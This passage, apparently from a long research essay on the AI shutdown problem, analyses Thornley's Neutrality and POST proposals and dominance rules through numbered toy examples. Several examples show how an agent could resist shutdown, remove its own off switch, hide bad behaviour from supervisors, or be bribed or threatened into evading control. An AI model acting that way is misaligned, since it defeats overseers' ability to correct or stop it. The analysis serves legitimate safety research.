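To get the second row, the agent commits to causing a press whenever it would otherwise earn $1 without one, and to preventing some presses when it could then earn $10. The total chance of a press is still 50%, and the agent earns more when there is no press. But people no longer control the button, because the agent has blocked 60% of the presses they would have made.

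This is another case of managing the news, so Neutrality offers limited protection. Suppose interfering costs the agent 50 cents whatever happens. Its average then falls from $1 to $0.50 if the button is pressed, and rises from $4.60 to $9.50 if it isn't. Neither interfering nor holding back is better in both cases. An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights adds the two averages for each option, gets $10 for interfering and $5.60 for holding back, and interferes.

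Wentworth noted that it is easy to build a fairly stupid agent with stable gaps, but hard to keep the gaps without limiting the agent's abilities or the range of situations it faces. Wentworth was unsure whether Petersen's proposal achieved this.

### Why Thornley thinks filled gaps may be harmless

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thornley answered that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't overturn a preference the agent already has. The paperclip agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, because allowing it gives one more paperclip than resisting at each run length.

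A critic might reply that the agent could learn to favor two paperclips in a long run over one in a short run, and then resist shutdown to get the long run. Thornley thinks a competent agent wouldn't do this. To fill the gap between the two runs through trading, it would have to choose between them as certainties, then later choose between allowing and resisting shutdown, when other results are also possible. It would have to raise the probability of those other results from zero, which an agent that updates by conditioning on evidence never does.

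This argument works better for a deployed agent than for one in training, because an agent in training does choose between runs of known length. If training also included series of trades between such runs, the agent might learn to favor one length, and the habit might persist after training. Developers can reduce this risk by controlling which trades appear in training and by testing the agent on isolated choices afterwards.

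The argument also doesn't resolve Wentworth's example. The agent there doesn't need to overturn an existing preference, because Neutrality doesn't determine whether it should interfere at that price.

Thornley adds that an "as if" preference may not have all the usual effects of a preference. A customer's plan might lead them always to refuse to swap pistachio for plain mint, yet they might still refuse to pay a cent for a better chance of getting pistachio. Thornley leaves open whether artificial agents would behave this way. An experiment could show whether a given agent does, by taking it through a souring pump and then offering to sell it a better chance of getting the option it kept.

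### Whether an agent has any reason to keep its gaps

An agent could also avoid money pumps by permanently filling the gaps in its preferences, as Thornley concedes in a footnote to *The Shutdown Problem*. His later paper argues that money pumps give an agent no reason to do this in advance if it can keep to a plan. Changing its preferences would also use resources, and if the change gained the agent nothing at any run length, Neutrality would rule it out.

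That shows only that the agent has no reason to give anything up to bring about the change. If the change required no sacrifice, or came about through further training, the agent might have no reason to prevent it. A gap is the absence of a preference, not something the agent values, and an agent doesn't obviously lose anything by acquiring a preference.

The paperclip example shows that the agent can still have such a reason. Suppose someone offers a neutral agent a free change that would make it value long runs. If it accepts, it will resist shutdown, and will make no paperclips in a short run and two in a long one. If it refuses, it will allow shutdown, and will make one paperclip in a short run and three in a long one. An agent that foresees this refuses, because accepting would mean one fewer paperclip at each length.

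This protection works only if the agent foresees a choice in which its new preferences would make it do worse. If the changed agent could resist shutdown without giving anything up, it would do as well as the original at each length, so the original has no reason under Neutrality to refuse the change. When the agent can gain by managing the news, it may even have a reason to accept. Developers who retrain an agent for usefulness shouldn't expect it to defend its gaps, and would need to test for them again.

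Gaps might also close as the agent learns more. Someone who can't choose between two careers may only be unsure which they would enjoy, and may form a preference once they find out. In the same footnote, Thornley replies that not all gaps depend on uncertainty. You can know exactly how two ice creams taste and what is in them, and still lack a preference between them, even if one is slightly improved. Thornley expects POST training to produce gaps of this kind, because developers can tell the agent exactly what each choice will lead to. The agent then has nothing left to learn about those options, so this worry is weaker for gaps produced by POST training than for gaps copied from undecided people.

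### Offers the agent didn't expect

To avoid missing a gain in the sweetening pump, the customer has to know that the offer of mint choc chip is coming. If the offer is only likely, the gain isn't sure, and an opportunistic agent may pass it up.

The larger the gap, the more likely the second offer must be before the customer has to swap. Suppose the chocolate chips are worth 50 cents to the customer, pistachio is worth $1 less than plain mint on the least favorable valuation, and the customer prefers a gamble if it is better on every valuation. If the second offer has probability *q*, swapping plain mint for pistachio gains at least 0.5*q* − (1 − *q*) dollars on average, so the customer must swap when *q* is above two-thirds. If a gap has no limit, as between trajectories of different lengths under POST, the swap is compulsory only when the second offer is certain, so an agent could turn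 down a 99% chance of an improvement and still count as opportunistic.

The customer may also not know that a second offer is possible. In a sweetening pump of this kind that Petersen considers, the customer sees only a choice between plain mint and pistachio, may keep the plain mint, and then discovers that pistachio would have led to mint choc chip. Petersen attributes the loss to the customer's ignorance, since someone exactly indifferent between plain mint and pistachio could make the same mistake. Gustafsson similarly limits money-pump arguments to agents that lose even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. So a loss of this kind doesn't prove that the customer is irrational, although the loss is just as large.

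Memory gives more protection against an unexpected souring. If the customer has swapped mint choc chip for pistachio and the shop then unexpectedly offers plain mint, they can remember what they gave up and refuse. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by applying it to the original tree with the new branches added. The customer must now choose pistachio over plain mint, even though they never considered the two together when planning. Petersen counts this as real trammelling.

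Petersen proves limits on how far it can go when there are no chance events:

- If a surprise brings new ways of reaching the same results, but no new results, no trammelling occurs.
- If it brings new results, the choice is still arbitrary between results that the agent can't compare, provided it prefers nothing else to any of them.
- If preferences and comparability are both transitive, at least one result in each comparability class keeps this protection.

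A comparability class is a set of results the agent can compare with each other but not with anything outside the set. If an agent can rank all trajectories of the same length but can't compare trajectories of different lengths, the trajectories of each length form a class. The best short trajectory and the best long one are then safe from trammelling, but the agent may come to reliably choose the best short trajectory over a mediocre long one.

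The ice cream customer doesn't meet the conditions for the last result, because comparability isn't transitive for them. They can compare pistachio with raisin mint, and raisin mint with plain mint, but not pistachio with plain mint. Comparability also isn't transitive for most other people whose gaps have limits. A POST agent's unlimited gaps are an advantage here.

The theorem is less useful for deployed agents. Under Neutrality+, an agent can compare all the options that Thornley expects it to face, so they form a single class and the theorem protects just one result. It therefore supports the gaps that developers create in training but implies little about the agent's choices afterwards.

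### Memory

An agent can refuse plain mint because it gave up mint choc chip only if it remembers giving it up. This need for memory is in tension with how developers train for POST. Thornley explains that the agent must not be able to observe or remember which run lengths it chose earlier in training. If it could, it might learn to alternate between lengths in a fixed order instead of choosing at random.

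These demands are compatible if the agent forgets between training episodes but remembers within each one. However, a deployed agent may deal with the same trader in many separate sessions. If it starts each session with no record of the last, a shop can offer pistachio for mint choc chip on Monday and plain mint for pistachio on Tuesday. An agent that chooses at random across gaps will end up worse off a quarter of the time, even if it keeps to its plan within each session. Developers could prevent this by giving the agent a record of what it has turned down, but they would then need to check that it still chooses at random between run lengths.

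### Whether keeping to a plan is irrational

Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice is that it violates Decision-Tree Separability, because it lets options the agent has already given up affect its choice.

Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a series of choices. Bradley's solution suggests that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. The customer under DSM shows how this might work. Their preferences between the two remaining cones don't change, but their earlier options affect which cone they may choose.

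Thornley avoids the dispute by arguing that people who build an agent need only know that it can make a plan and keep to it, whether or not philosophers would call this rational. This reply succeeds against an argument about rationality, but designers also have to consider whether training will produce this ability and whether a capable agent will keep it. DSM has an advantage here because an agent that uses its memory only to break ties gives up nothing it prefers by following the rule, whereas an agent that must act against its current preferences has a reason to abandon its plan.

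Full resoluteness also weakens one of Thornley's own safety arguments. In the coin-toss example of managing the news, Thornley assumes that the agent must spend resources to bind itself before the toss, for instance by building a robot. A resolute agent can bind itself just by making a plan, without spending those resources.

Suppose resisting after tails costs 25 cents. The table compares the two plans before the toss.

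| Plan | Average in a short run | Average in a long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown after tails | $2 | $2.50 | 4.50 |
| Resist shutdown after tails | $1.75 | About $3.22 | About 4.97 |

An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights chooses the plan to resist, unless it has a better option, such as arranging its own early shutdown on heads. Once the coin lands tails, allowing shutdown is 25 cents better at each length, but a fully resolute agent resists anyway because that was its plan.

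A neutral agent that reconsiders at each step and uses DSM only to break ties would allow shutdown, because it prefers to after the coin lands tails. But because it reconsiders, a trader can exploit its violation of Independence to take 50 cents from it. A designer who cares most about shutdown should accept that loss and train the agent to remember what it has turned down, without training it to carry out plans it no longer prefers.

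## Dominance with the wrong objective or the wrong model

An agent can follow a dominance rule perfectly and still choose badly if it ranks outcomes wrongly, leaves out something its users care about, or has the wrong list of ways the world could turn out. These errors need separate treatment because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### An agent that wants the wrong thing

Suppose a company trains a neutral agent to handle complaints, and the agent ends up caring only about how many it closes. It can read complaints and resolve 10 an hour, or close 50 an hour unread. The second option closes more complaints at every run length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it. An agent that chose between the two at random would resolve some complaints.

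The company can still turn the agent off. In the 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley says that his proposal doesn't solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want them to want. Trainers may still reward the wrong behavior, and the agent may still learn the wrong lesson or deceive them to protect its goal. But Thornley argues that under his proposal these problems affect only preferences between trajectories of the same length, so they don't lead the agent to resist shutdown. He adds that a deployed agent won't hide its bad preferences, because hiding them has a downside for the agent and affects only the timing of shutdown.

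But hiding can also let the agent close more complaints later. Suppose the company would respond to the discovery by assigning a supervisor who makes the agent read everything. If the agent works openly, it closes 50 complaints in the first hour and, if it is still running, 10 in the second. If it spends part of the first hour faking notes, it closes 45 and then 50. Working openly closes more complaints in a one-hour run (50 to 45), but hiding closes more in a two-hour run (95 to 60), so Neutrality doesn't rule out hiding. An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights will hide.

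An off switch also helps only once someone notices a problem. If the company first reviews the agent's work after 160 hours, the agent will already have closed 8,000 complaints unread. If one of them warned of a faulty heater that has since caused a fire, reopening it won't undo the damage.

### Blocking the button by accident

Neutrality stops an agent from making sacrifices to avoid shutdown, but an agent can also avoid shutdown without sacrificing anything. In an example from Thornley, the paperclip agent builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent gives up no paperclips by covering the button, so no alternative is better for it, and the argument that it will allow shutdown doesn't apply.

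Thornley doesn't consider this a serious obstacle, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. Developers can install several ways to shut the agent down, and it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. If it has an independent 10% chance of blocking each of three mechanisms, it has a 0.1% chance of blocking all three. But the mechanisms may share a weakness. If there is also a 1% chance that the agent cuts the network connection they all use, the total risk is about 1.1%, and adding more mechanisms that use the same network can't bring it below 1%.

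Developers have another reason to install a second button. If the covered button were the only one, people would have to clear the factory to reach it, and the agent might want to stop them just to keep making paperclips. Suppose the factory makes five paperclips per timestep, defending it means making one fewer, and the agent makes none after people clear it.

| Option | Short run | Long run | Sum |
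|---|---|---|---|
| Let people clear the factory | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Defend the factory | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Neither option dominates, and an agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights defends the factory. The agent would then be deliberately keeping the button covered, although it first covered it by accident.

In a comment on the 2024 post, Ryan Greenblatt argued that tricking people or hiding things from them will often help an agent achieve more within a run of a given length, and will also tend to prevent shutdown. Greenblatt doubted that "incidental" was a good description of this side effect. Extra buttons don't help here, because people who don't know that anything is wrong have no reason to press one.

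Another reader asked about a persuasive agent that can finish a sentence in two equally useful ways, one of which makes the user more reluctant to shut it down. Thornley replied that the agent would choose between them at random, so it wouldn't reliably delay shutdown. This reply doesn't cover Greenblatt's cases, because in those cases deception gets the agent more of what it wants.

Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Repairing a broken button uses resources and makes early shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent won't do it unless it values the repair itself. Thornley expects that developers would have to train the agent to value repairs as a separate goal, but thinks POST would make that easier. In his example, a repair requires connecting ten wires, but connecting nine satisfies the agent's learned urge to fix the button. An agent that maximizes money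 has a strong reason to stop at nine, because a working button could cut its run short. A POST agent doesn't have that reason, though Thornley assumes that the real and fake repairs take equal effort. If the tenth wire takes any extra effort, the POST agent also stops at nine.

### Keeping every plan that might be best

When a single objective may be wrong, a planner can use a set of candidate objectives and keep every plan that might be best. Researchers often study such planners in Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, which affects its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

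*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that rewards are harder to specify than the probabilities of moving between states. It calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for some reward function that the designer considers possible. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) similarly defines the undominated set, for agents with several objectives, as all policies that are optimal for some possible utility function.

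Keeping only the plans that are best on at least one utility function differs from comparing plans in pairs, which keeps a plan unless a single alternative beats it on every function in the list. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes both methods. Suppose three plans score (10, 2), (6, 6) and (1, 9) on two objectives. Pairwise comparison keeps all three. The other method drops the compromise, (6, 6), because it is best on neither objective, unless the list also includes weighted averages of the two. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the plans score 5.6, 6 and 5.4, so the compromise is best.

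Planners use these sets when the weights on the objectives aren't known yet. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a planner that returns several policies, from which someone chooses one before the agent acts. To save work, the planner can return a coverage set, which needs only one optimal policy for each possible weighting. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) builds its undominated set with stochastic dominance, so it contains a best policy for every utility function that increases with the returns. More recent work on coverage sets includes *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026).

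### An objective that nobody listed

These guarantees cover only the listed objectives. For example, a planner might compare three chemical plant designs by output and savings but leave out their effect on the river, even though any score below zero on that objective is unacceptable.

| Plan | Output | Savings | River (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −50 |
| B | 6 | 6 | −20 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 |

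B beats C by a point on both listed objectives, so the planner discards C, the only acceptable plan. Uncertainty about how to weigh output against savings doesn't prevent this, because B beats C under every weighting. A reviewer may think of the river and reject both A and B, but won't see C.

A coverage set can leave out even more. Suppose a fourth plan also scored (6, 6) but left the river clean. The undominated set would include both this plan and B, but a coverage set needs only one of them. The survey calls such extra policies redundant, but they are redundant only if the list of objectives is complete.

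Adding the river to the list of objectives stops the planner from discarding C, the right plan, because neither A nor B matches C's score on the river. But A and B each beat C on at least one other objective, so the planner keeps them too and no longer discards any plan.

The same thing happens with more plans. Suppose a planner has 100 plans with independent, random scores on every objective. With two objectives, about 5 plans survive pairwise comparison on average. With three, about 14 survive, and with ten, more than 90. Real objectives often rise and fall together, which slows this growth. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that undominated sets also become "significantly larger" when the utility function may be any increasing function of the objectives, not just a weighted sum.

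The planner then needs another rule to choose among the survivors. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses minimax regret. A plan's regret on an objective is how far it falls short of the best available score, and the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With the river included, the largest regrets are 58 for A, 28 for B and 5 for C, so the planner chooses C. Without the river, they are 4, 4 and 5, and C comes last. Minimax regret limits the worst loss only across the objectives in the set.

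It also depends on the units. If the river scores were a hundredth as large, C would come last even with the river on the list. Dominance avoids this problem because it never compares one objective's units with another's, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a small loss from a disaster.

Designers could also discard a plan only when it loses by a clear margin. C loses to B by one point on each listed objective, so a two-point margin would keep it. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar rule for people who can't tell two close options apart. Even with a margin, designers would discard a plan that protected the river but greatly reduced both output and savings.

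### A wrong list of states

The earlier delivery robot kept both the bridge and the main road as options because it knew the bridge might be closed. If it had overlooked that possibility, it would have considered only the state where the bridge was open. The bridge would have scored 10 and the main road 6, so the main road would have looked dominated. If the robot had considered that a flood might close the main road, as well as the possible bridge closure, the back road could also have remained an option.

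In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) make the general point that some actions will wrongly count as dominated if the list of states is smaller than is realistic, and some will wrongly count as undominated if it is larger. They call the two extremes "incredible certitude", which relies on unfounded assumptions, and "nihilism", which ignores credible information. They suggest that intelligence, broadly understood, might be the general ability to specify a realistic list.

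They mainly study missing data, where the list depends heavily on what people assume. Suppose doctors know that 60% of patients recover with treatment Y. For treatment X, they lost track of 20% of patients, and 70% of the others recovered. The calculation below uses Dominitz and Manski's method.

| Assumption about the missing patients | Recovery rate with X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They recovered as often as the others | 70% | X dominates Y |
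| Any number of them may have recovered | 56% to 76% | Neither dominates |
| At least 30% of them recovered | 62% to 76% | X dominates Y |

A larger study that lost track of the same share of patients would not narrow the range in the second row. Dominitz and Manski see no sign so far that the dominant kind of machine-learning system will choose such assumptions better than people do. They worry that the mainstream approach to missing data may do more harm than good. An agent that automatically made the first assumption would discard Y with complete confidence.

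When a planner shows its list of plans to a person, listing too many is usually safer than listing too few, because the person can still reject bad plans. Keeping too many options is not safer for an agent that relies on Neutrality to allow shutdown. If the agent gives too much weight to far-fetched ways in which resisting shutdown might benefit it, resisting may no longer look dominated, and Neutrality would then no longer rule it out.

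### Whose beliefs define the comparison

Timestep Dominance compares expected results, which depend on someone's beliefs. Greenblatt asked whose beliefs Thornley had in mind. If they are the agent's, trainers have to teach a comparison that they can't observe, and the agent's beliefs may not even be coherent. If they come from an idealized description of the environment, the agent will often be unsure which options are dominated. Greenblatt wasn't sure, but suspected that this might cripple the agent even more.

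Thornley answered that he meant the agent's own beliefs, and that trainers don't need to know them in detail. An agent that performs well in training must have learned certain facts, for example that resisting shutdown uses resources it could have spent on its goal. Trainers can set up choices in which one option really is dominated and give the agent less reward for taking it. They can then be fairly confident that the agent also sees that option as dominated.

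This is a good answer about training, but a deployed agent can still be wrong about something new. Suppose the paperclip agent mistakenly believes that its shutdown software uses a lot of computing power. The table shows how many paperclips it expects to make and how many it would really make.

| Option | Agent's estimate: short run, long run | True figures: short run, long run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
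| Remove the software | 1.05, 3.25 | 0.95, 2.95 |

Leaving the software alone dominates on the true figures, but removing it dominates on the agent's estimates, so the agent follows the rule exactly and removes its own off switch. If the agent used its designers' beliefs instead, it would avoid this mistake but repeat theirs, and it couldn't use anything it knew that they didn't.

Greenblatt also objected that the rule is extremely sensitive to situations that almost never occur. An agent that has misbehaved badly still has to consider what it would achieve if nobody shut it down. Suppose allowing shutdown leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a long run, in which the agent would make three paperclips. If the agent mistakenly expects to make only one, and resisting would give it two in a long run, allowing shutdown no longer dominates. This mistake changes the expected total by only two millionths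 of a paperclip, so it would barely affect an expected utility maximizer. Trainers are unlikely to correct it, because such runs almost never occur in training.

Thornley replied that expected utility maximizers, strictly speaking, also have to consider very unlikely situations, and that both kinds of agent can use rough habits instead. An agent might first learn not to use resources to change when shutdown happens, then replace this habit with Timestep Dominance when it reflects on its principles. Greenblatt accepted that this might work for an agent's abilities, but doubted that its motives would carry over to new situations in the same way. The habit may be safer than the rule, since an agent that refuses to use any resources to resist shutdown doesn't have to consider the one-in-a-million run.

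### Uncertainty and absolute priorities

Another approach is to avoid giving the agent a fixed objective of its own. In a December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues analyze an "AI assistance game", in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's behavior. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either approves the action or switches the robot off.

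Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Deferring is worth 6 if the person always judges correctly, and 3 if the person is wrong 30% of the time. But if the robot were certain the action was worth 10, it would expect only 7 from deferring to the fallible person, so it would act without asking.

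Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under human supervision if the person is rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot may not stay under supervision unless it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. It must also allow for incomplete preferences, or it will treat a person who wavers as irrational and have less reason to defer.

Deferring to a person gives some protection against a missing objective, because the person can reject a plan that would pollute the river even if the robot has never considered the river. But the person can judge only the plans the robot proposes. If the robot has already discarded plan C, it will offer A or B, and the person can only switch the robot off.

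For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues use non-Archimedean preferences. On an Archimedean scale, enough small gains always outweigh a large loss. If evading a shutdown instruction carries a penalty of 1,000, for example, an agent will evade it for a task worth 1,001. They instead give the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. The priority depends on what the person has said, so the agent has no reason to shut down when the person wants it to continue. They acknowledge that this priority is hard to learn from preference data.

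A pure dominance rule can't enforce such a priority. If the objectives are obedience and money, obeying might score (1, $0) and evading (0, $1 million). Neither dominates, so the rule permits both. Neutrality isn't defined in terms of obedience, so it permits evasion when the agent gives up nothing to do it. Lexical priority forbids evasion even when the agent gives up nothing or the evasion is extremely profitable. But the agent then has to recognize what counts as evasion, which depends on the complicated human preferences that Thornley hoped to avoid relying on.

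Absolute priorities can also lead to strange choices when the agent is uncertain. If it ranks options by their chance of obeying an instruction, it will abandon any task, however valuable, to raise that chance from 99.90% to 99.91%. Developers could set a threshold above which further improvements don't count, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept for the sake of the task.

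## Dominance rules against other players

Whether a bridge is open doesn't depend on the route a delivery robot plans to take, but another player can work out which rule the robot follows and choose accordingly.

### Dominance in games

In game theory, a strategy is a player's complete plan of action, and the cases to compare are the strategies the other players might choose. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. The table gives the years in prison each would serve.

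| | Second suspect stays silent | Second suspect confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First suspect stays silent | 1 year each | First 10 years, second 0 |
| First suspect confesses | First 0 years, second 10 | 5 years each |

Confessing shortens the first suspect's sentence by one year if the second stays silent and by five years if the second confesses. The same is true for the second suspect. Both therefore confess and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

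Neither suspect commits the fallacy that Jeffrey described, because neither choice affects the other. An expected utility maximizer who cared only about their own sentence would also confess, however likely they thought the other was to stay silent. To do better, the suspects need a different game, such as one where they will meet again or can punish a confession. Two copies of the same program are a special case, because each copy's choice is strong evidence of what the other will do. People disagree about whether that gives a copy a reason to stay silent, and the dispute is much the same as the one over Newcomb's problem.

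In many other games, no strategy dominates any other. For example, the best side of the road to drive on is whichever side everyone else uses, so an agent restricted only by statewise dominance may choose either. If it chooses at random where everyone keeps right, it will be on the wrong side half the time. Stochastic dominance rules out driving on the left if the agent is 99% sure that the others keep right, because keeping right gives it a better chance of avoiding a crash. But stochastic dominance doesn't help two hunters who can each catch a $2 hare alone, or catch a stag together and get $5 each. A hunter who is 90% sure that the other will go for the stag expects $4.50 from joining in but might get nothing, while the hare guarantees $2, so neither choice stochastically dominates the other.

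If you expect your opponent never to choose a dominated strategy, you can cross out any such strategy and check whether one of your own now dominates another. In a finite game, the order of crossing out doesn't matter if you remove only strategies that are worse than some alternative in every case. The order can matter under weak dominance, which also removes strategies that are no better than an alternative in any case and worse in at least one. The rules proposed for AI agents use weak dominance. The table shows a game between an agent and a supplier, with the agent's payoff first.

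| Agent's choice | Supplier chooses Left | Supplier chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $1, $1 | $0, $0 |
| Middle | $1, $1 | $2, $1 |
| Bottom | $0, $0 | $2, $1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If the players cross out Top first, Right weakly dominates Left for the supplier, and the agent gets $2. If they cross out Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and the agent gets $1. If they cross out both at once, the agent chooses Middle but can't tell what the supplier will do. So a designer who wants an agent to reason this way has to specify the order of elimination as well as the rule.

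### Paying an agent to get itself shut down

Outsiders can also change the options an agent faces. The 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem* lists this as an unsolved issue, because other agents might have to pay very little to get an agent that obeys Timestep Dominance to do undesirable things. Thornley's later paper has no section on it. An invented example shows how little they could have to pay.

Suppose a shop uses a neutral agent whose only goal is to increase the shop's bank balance. If the agent is still running tomorrow, it will earn $100. A rival offers it one cent to connect to a server that the agent's operators have on a watch list. The connection is harmless, but it will alarm the operators and raise the chance of shutdown tonight from 1% to 99%.

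| Option | If shut down tonight | If still running tomorrow | Chance of shutdown tonight | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $100 | 1% | $99 |
| Accept | $0.01 | $100.01 | 99% | $1.01 |

Accepting is a cent better at each run length, so Neutrality requires the agent to accept. The agent is reckless in the same way as when it steals a dollar, but now the offer comes from someone who profits from the shutdown. An agent that maximized the shop's expected balance would demand more than $98. The neutral agent would still accept one cent even if it were due to earn $1 million tomorrow. A competitor can therefore cause the unlimited losses described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* almost for free.

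Thornley assumes that an agent loses something by resisting shutdown and by seeking it. Both assumptions can fail if an outsider makes up the loss. In the paperclip example, the agent ends up with one fewer paperclip at each run length if it resists. Suppose a thief who is secretly using the agent offers it enough wire for 1.1 paperclips if it resists. Resisting then gives 1.1 paperclips in a short run and 3.1 in a long one, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3, so Neutrality now requires the agent to resist. This is worse than the attack on the shop, because people may be unable to turn the agent off and retrain it.

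An outsider can also use a decoy to make an agent drop a good option. In Exploit or Invest, the investment pays nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes later. Suppose a fraudulent fund offers a cent now and $3.01 later, but joining it makes early shutdown 99% likely. The agent rejects the honest investment because the fund dominates it, and the fund will rarely have to pay the $3.01.

These attacks work best when the act does no harm except by changing the chance of shutdown. If connecting to the server would also lose the shop ten cents' worth of customers in a long run, the rival's cent would no longer be enough. Developers could train the agent to dislike such acts, but a dislike worth $5 would only raise the payment the rival needs to make to just over $5, still far below $98. Operators have better protection if they control who can offer the agent payments and can check a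 false alarm and restart the agent quickly.

### Bets on when shutdown will come

Neutrality+, unlike Neutrality alone, settles whether to accept a bet that pays at one run length and loses at the others, and it does so in a way an outsider can exploit. In a second invented example, shutdown could come at any of 100 times, and the agent weights all 100 run lengths equally. A trader offers it a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if shutdown comes at time 37, which the agent thinks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

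The ticket costs the agent $1 at each of the 100 lengths and pays $1,000 at one of them. Buying it raises the agent's score by $900, so the agent buys. But by the agent's own beliefs, the ticket pays only ten cents on average, an expected loss of 90 cents. The agent would pay up to $10, because equal weights make it bet as if each length had a 1% chance. It would also buy more tickets for the same length, since each one adds as much to its score as the first. A thousand tickets would cost $1,000 and pay $100 on average.

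This is a loss for the user, who wanted the money, but the agent doesn't count it as one because it ignores how likely each run length is.

The loss isn't certain, because the agent gains $999 on a single ticket if shutdown comes at time 37. Selling a ticket for every time wouldn't guarantee the trader a profit either, because the agent would pay at most $10 for each, or $1,000 for the full set, and exactly one ticket would pay out $1,000. The agent is protected from a Dutch book because its weights add up to 100%, as probabilities do. The trader can only expect to profit on average, by selling tickets for times the agent overweights.

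A trader who controls the shutdown button can guarantee a profit by never pressing it at time 37. The agent may know this and still buy a ticket, as long as it assigns some probability to shutdown at that time. A probability of one in a billion counts as much as any other, but if it were exactly zero, that run length would drop out of the sum and the agent would refuse the ticket.

The trader can make even more by reversing the bet. Suppose the trader gives the agent $1 in exchange for a promise to pay $99 if shutdown comes at time 37. The agent gains $1 at each of the 100 lengths and loses $99 at one, so its score rises by $1 and it accepts, even if it can predict what the trader will do next. The trader then presses the button at time 37 and collects $99.

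More realistic weights protect the agent from a trader who can't affect when shutdown comes, but make it more vulnerable to one who controls the button. If the agent's weight for time 37 were 1 in 10,000, it would pay no more than ten cents for the original ticket. But it would also accept $1 for a promise to pay $9,999 if shutdown came at that time. This bet is roughly fair on average if the trader can't affect the timing, but a trader with the button can collect the full amount. An expected utility maximizer would consider who controlled the button and refuse.

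Developers could forbid the agent from betting on its own shutdown, but ordinary contracts can contain the same bet. For example, a supplier might offer a $1 discount in return for a $99 cancellation fee that applies only if the agent shuts down in a particular week.

### Threats and standoffs

The agent's lack of concern about run length also protects it from some threats. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to send the operators a false report, which would make shutdown tonight 99% likely, unless the shop's agent pays $10. Paying leaves the agent $10 worse off at each run length, so it refuses. An agent that maximized the shop's expected balance would pay up to $98. A blackmailer who knows the agent is neutral has little reason to make the threat, but one who doesn't know may carry it out, and the shop will then probably lose the next day's earnings.

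Threats still work when they target something the agent values within each run length. If the blackmailer can take $20 from the shop's account tonight, paying $10 to prevent this is better at every run length, so the agent pays.

Such a threat can also make the agent resist shutdown. Suppose someone will destroy two paperclips from the paperclip agent's stock unless it resists. Under this threat, allowing shutdown changes the stock by −1 in a short run and +1 in a long one, while resisting changes it by 0 and +2. Neutrality requires the agent to resist because resisting gives more paperclips in both cases. If the agent complies, the person doesn't have to carry out the threat, whereas a bribe would have to be delivered.

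People can use the same kind of pressure to prevent resistance. Thornley, for example, suggests pledging to stop trading with agents that resist. But losing trade hurts an agent only while it is still running. If an agent caught resisting in the thief's bribe example would lose trade worth 0.3 paperclips in a long run, resisting would give it 1.1 paperclips in a short run and 2.8 in a long one, while allowing shutdown would give it 1 and 3. Neither option dominates the other, so an agent restricted only by Neutrality and Maximality would choose at random. An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights would allow shutdown, because those payoffs add up to 4 rather than 3.9.

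Neutral agents can also be stubborn negotiators. In another invented case, the agents of two shops want the last $10 worth of a product. If only one insists, it gets everything. If both give way, they split it. If both insist, neither gets any, and there is a 99% chance that their operators shut them both down tonight. Otherwise, the chance of shutdown is 1%. An agent still running tomorrow would again earn $100. The table shows the choice for an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to insist or give way.

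| Option | Average if shut down tonight | Average if still running | Chance of still running | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | $2.50 | $102.50 | 99% | $101.50 |
| Insist | $0.10 | $109.90 | 50% | $55 |

The run length is evidence about the other agent's choice. If the agent insists, the other probably gave way if the agent keeps running, and probably insisted too if the agent is shut down. Neutrality therefore doesn't settle the choice, since giving way is better in a short run and insisting is better in a long one. With equal weights, an agent that follows Neutrality+ insists, because the total is $110 for insisting and $105 for giving way. It would insist even if it thought the other agent had a 90% chance of insisting.

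This stubbornness helps the shop if the other agent is an ordinary maximizer that knows it is facing a Neutrality+ agent, because the maximizer will give way. But if both agents follow Neutrality+, both will insist, and each shop will probably lose the next day's $100. Both shops would have done better with agents that gave way.

### Copies and other successors

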